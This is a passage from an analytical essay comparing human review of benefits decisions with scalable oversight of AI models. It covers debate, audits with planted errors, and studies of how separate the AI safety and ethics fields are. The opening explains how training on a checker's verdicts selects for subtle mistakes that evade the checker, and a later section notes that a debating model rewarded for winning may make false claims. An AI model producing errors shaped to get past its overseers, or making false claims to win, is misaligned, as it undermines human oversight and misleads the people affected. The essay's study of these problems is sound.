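
A bigger difference is that training can favor mistakes that get past the checker. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, half of them obvious and half subtle, and a checker catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. She catches 50 and misses 5 obvious ones and 45 subtle ones. If the developer trains the next model to imitate the answers she accepted, and its mistakes have the same mix as the ones she missed, 90% of them will be subtle. She will catch only 18 of every 100, although her ability hasn't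 changed.

Benefits software doesn't normally adapt to the caseworker like this. But if the office retrains the software on the flags she confirmed, the false flags she let through will be labelled as real overpayments in the training data, and the software may learn to produce more of them. So whether mistakes adapt to the checker depends on how an organisation uses the verdicts, and both kinds of organisation can get this wrong.

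Even if people failed for the same reasons everywhere, the claim that one body of research can serve both fields could mean that it would help both or that it would be enough for both. Research on how people miss errors can help both. For example, a benefits office and an AI developer can both test their overseers with planted mistakes. But this research would be enough only if catching errors were the only goal in both fields, and claimants are owed more than having errors caught.

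### Cases, policies and standing

| | Review of decisions about people | Oversight of capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | What the law and the facts entitle the person to, or what a fair procedure decides | Often a fact or a standard of quality that nobody can yet confirm |
| Standing to object | The decision subject, or a body acting for him or her | Usually nobody outside the developer has a right to object |
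| Unit | Mainly the individual case | Mainly a model's behaviour across many cases |
| Errors selected to pass the check | Not usually | Yes, if the developer trains on the checker's verdicts |
| Remedy | Reverse the decision and repair the loss | Correct or withdraw the output, retrain the model or withhold it |

The cleaner's case had a correct answer before anyone reviewed it, because her employer had paid her a specific amount. Other decisions about people have no such answer. Two fair-minded teachers might disagree about how much allowance to make for a student who looks after younger siblings, and whether the student can accept the result depends partly on who decided and whether they listened. A proof, by contrast, is valid or invalid regardless of who checks it. But the fields differ less when raters choose between two answers about abortion or how to discipline a child. A careful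 rater can pick either answer, and the people who will use the model had no say in choosing the raters.

The difference in unit affects how much random error an organisation can tolerate. Suppose an overseer gives 100,000 verdicts and 5% are wrong at random. If the verdicts train a model, most of the mistakes cancel out and the model can still learn correctly. If they decide benefit claims, 5,000 people receive a wrong decision, and a mistake in one person's case does not offset a mistake in another's.

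Systematic errors are dangerous in both settings. Accountability most resembles alignment work when it supervises a whole method, which individual rulings failed to do for Robodebt. In alignment, a single flaw in a reward model can affect every answer a system gives. The remedies differ, however. Fixing the benefits office's software will stop it from creating false debts, but the cleaner won't get her £1,900 back unless someone repays her.

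### The silent overseer and the perfect tribunal

Suppose the benefits office finds an overseer who never makes a mistake. She reviews all 10,000 claims, cancels every false flag and finds every missed overpayment, but she gives no reasons and hears no one. An alignment researcher would be delighted to have an overseer like this for a mathematics model, because a developer could train on her verdicts and use them to stop bad output. Yet nobody can contest the benefits office's decisions.

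If appeals exist only to correct mistakes, the cleaner has lost nothing, because there are no mistakes to correct. But one could argue that the state owes her reasons and a chance to speak before it takes her money, even when it is right. Not everyone will accept this, and people who do may disagree about how much accuracy they would give up for it.

A different reply is that nobody could tell from the decisions alone that the overseer was perfect. Claimants who disagreed with her would hear nothing from her, whether she was always right or wrong 5% of the time. An audit with known answers could show that she gets the facts right. It would be less useful where people disagree about what the rules should be, because the auditors would first have to decide which answers to count as correct. An overseer who applied a bad rule perfectly would pass an audit based on that rule.

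Now imagine a tribunal that hears every appeal for free and always reaches the right decision within a day. The same office also uses software to choose which claimants to invite to apply for a hardship grant, and the software wrongly passes over 1,000 people. The office doesn't write to people it hasn't invited. If 20 of them hear about the grant from a neighbour and appeal, the tribunal corrects those 20 mistakes and the other 980 remain.

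The office could write to everyone it passed over, which would help those who can tell from the conditions that they qualify. But if the software ranks people against one another, a claimant can't tell from her own letter whether it ranked her unfairly. To find the remaining mistakes, someone has to look at files that nobody has complained about. Methods from scalable oversight could help. For example, a model could search those files for people who seem to qualify and point to the relevant lines for a caseworker to check. The tribunal would still be needed for people whose files were wrong in ways that neither the model nor the caseworker could see.

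### Debate and a court hearing

AI debate resembles an adversarial hearing, in which two sides present their cases to a judge or jury. In both, the person deciding can't investigate everything, so each side has a reason to point out what the other left out. Both also need rules to limit empty persuasion. Courts exclude some evidence and cap the length of written arguments, and researchers at Google DeepMind had to cap the length of a model's critiques.

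The cleaner and a debating model, however, argue for different reasons. The cleaner disputes the debt because she believes she owes nothing and stands to lose £1,900. A debating model argues for a side because a researcher assigned that side, or because training rewarded the model for objecting. It has no stake in the outcome beyond that reward, and would argue the opposite just as readily if assigned the other side.

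The cleaner also knows things that are not in the file. If two copies of one model debate her case, they have the same training and usually the same documents. One copy can point out that the March wages appear twice, but neither can report that her employer paid her only once unless a document shows it. Debate is good at exposing flaws in an argument, but it can't supply a fact that neither side has, and a missing fact often decides a benefits appeal.

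Parties in a lawsuit also choose whether to fight, concede a point or settle, and the court can learn something about the strength of the case from these choices. To make a debate work more like a lawsuit, researchers would need to reward a model for conceding when it is wrong.

Debate between two copies of the same model has one advantage over many real hearings, which is that the two sides are equally skilled. In a hearing, a claimant without a lawyer may face a department that has handled thousands of similar cases. Tribunals that hear benefits appeals often reduce this imbalance by asking questions themselves.

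Hearings are also partly for the person who speaks. If the cleaner loses, she should at least learn why her argument failed, and she may be able to appeal to a higher court. When a debating model loses, nobody owes it an explanation, and the developer lowers its reward and adjusts it to do better next time.

An office could combine the two procedures by giving the cleaner a model to argue her case. The model would have her payslips and her account of what happened, so the debate would include what she knows. She would need to be able to correct the model, since one rewarded for winning might make claims on her behalf that she knows are false.

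### How separate the fields are

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If authors had paired up regardless of field, the figure would have been about half.

The 83.1% may make the fields look more separate than they are, because 2,328 of those authors (51%) had a mixed record of safety and ethics work, and the calculation seems to have either left them out or assigned them to a side. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher were with other ethics researchers. If 120 collaborations involve a safety researcher and 100 involve an ethics researcher, about 88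 of the 120 and 68 of the 100 stay within the field, which leaves the same 32 between the fields. That makes 188 collaborations in all, of which 156 (83%) are within a field. The three figures fit together like this only if every author counts as either safety or ethics.

Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. They calculated the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. The share was 16.9% for pairs with one author from each field, 23.6% for safety pairs and 15.0% for ethics pairs. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom.

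In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how much AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with the other field. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. They had a language model read the 3,536 papers available in full and score each from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. They classed a paper as disengaged if it scored below 3 on both, as 95.4% did.

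A shared topic does not count as engagement on this scale. If a safety researcher used studies of automation bias to design a better judge for AI debates but never discussed AI ethics as a field, the paper would probably count as disengaged. The 95.4% is therefore better evidence that researchers seldom discuss the other field's views than that they seldom use its findings. The scores are also debatable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

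Their classification puts the two kinds of oversight in different fields. The ethics list of remedies includes "human-in-the-loop for high-stakes use" (76 papers), over- and under-reliance on AI (110), automation bias (38) and redress and liability (72). The safety list includes "scalable oversight frameworks" (29 papers) but has no category for automation bias or redress. Roytburg and Miller's search terms make the same division, with "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" under ethics and "scalable oversight" under safety. Both studies separated the two kinds of oversight before measuring anything, so neither can show whether they are one problem.

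Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a model identify the themes of the 163 papers that were not disengaged. It gave the label "Human oversight and decision authority" to 20% of the 59 papers that both engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, and "Human overreliance on AI" to only 3%, or about two papers. These numbers are small and no person checked them independently. But they suggest that people who try to connect the fields write more about who should have authority over AI than about whether that person can use that authority well, even though the experimental evidence is on the second question.

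The fields seem to meet more often over values. Among papers that engaged closely with the other field, whether to combine the two or to attack it, between a quarter and three-eighths dealt with moral reasoning or with how to train models on human preferences. About a tenth of disengaged papers dealt with each. None of the five areas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest for joint work is how people check a machine's output. The closest is public oversight of AI developers through audits and incident reports.

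### The case against joining them

Some critics think attention to future AI comes at the expense of people harmed by current systems. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, said a focus on controlling AI that doesn't exist yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon". Myers West, who surveyed social media users about their appeals, wants people to tackle problems such as biased systems and leaks of private data. Roytburg and Miller say the underlying worry is that money, talent and attention are limited, so fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative risks.

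Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh reply that work on one set of problems can help with the other. That may be true, but it doesn't answer an objection about priorities, because research can be useful to claimants and still be a worse use of money than paying for welfare lawyers. Prunkl and Whittlestone's reply is more helpful because it separates how advanced a system is from when its effects arrive. People already approve code they haven't understood, so the difficulty of judging AI output is already a concern.

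The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Better methods for judging complex arguments would have done little for Robodebt's victims, because a tribunal member had already found the fault. In the hardship-grant example, however, nobody has found the mistakes, so a better way to search thousands of files could help people this year.

Some ethics researchers also doubt the premise that AI is becoming too capable to supervise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one paper's objection that, before AI can be dangerous because it works too well, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". This objection applies to the benefits software described earlier. Most of the software's flags are false, and a cleverer way of judging them would distract the office from fixing the software. The objection applies less well where a model is usually right.

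Roytburg and Miller report that engineers, in turn, find many ethics recommendations too vague to build into a system. "Justice" is hard to turn into code, but contestability is much more specific, and an office can check each part of it, from notice to repayment.

Combining the fields could also add to the vagueness that Manheim and Homewood criticise in rules on human oversight. If legislators think there is only one problem, a company might offer evidence that its reviewers catch planted errors instead of hearing the people its decisions affect. Another might cite its complaints form as proof that it can supervise a model nobody understands. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly warn that organisations may invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing what they do.

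They do not think that the fields should merge. Some disagreements reflect different values, and separate groups may find things that a single group would miss. They recommend joint work on particular problems and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies can or should unite. They think that if the fields stay apart, each may rediscover what the other already knows. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits avoid this duplication by drawing on research from both fields.

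Stix and Maas's idea of agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons for it seems well suited to oversight. For example, people in both fields could support requiring any organisation that cites human oversight as a safeguard to publish how many planted errors its overseers catch and how many correct results they reject. Some might support it out of concern for benefit claimants, others out of concern about future AI models. The cleaner would still need a separate right to be heard under this rule.
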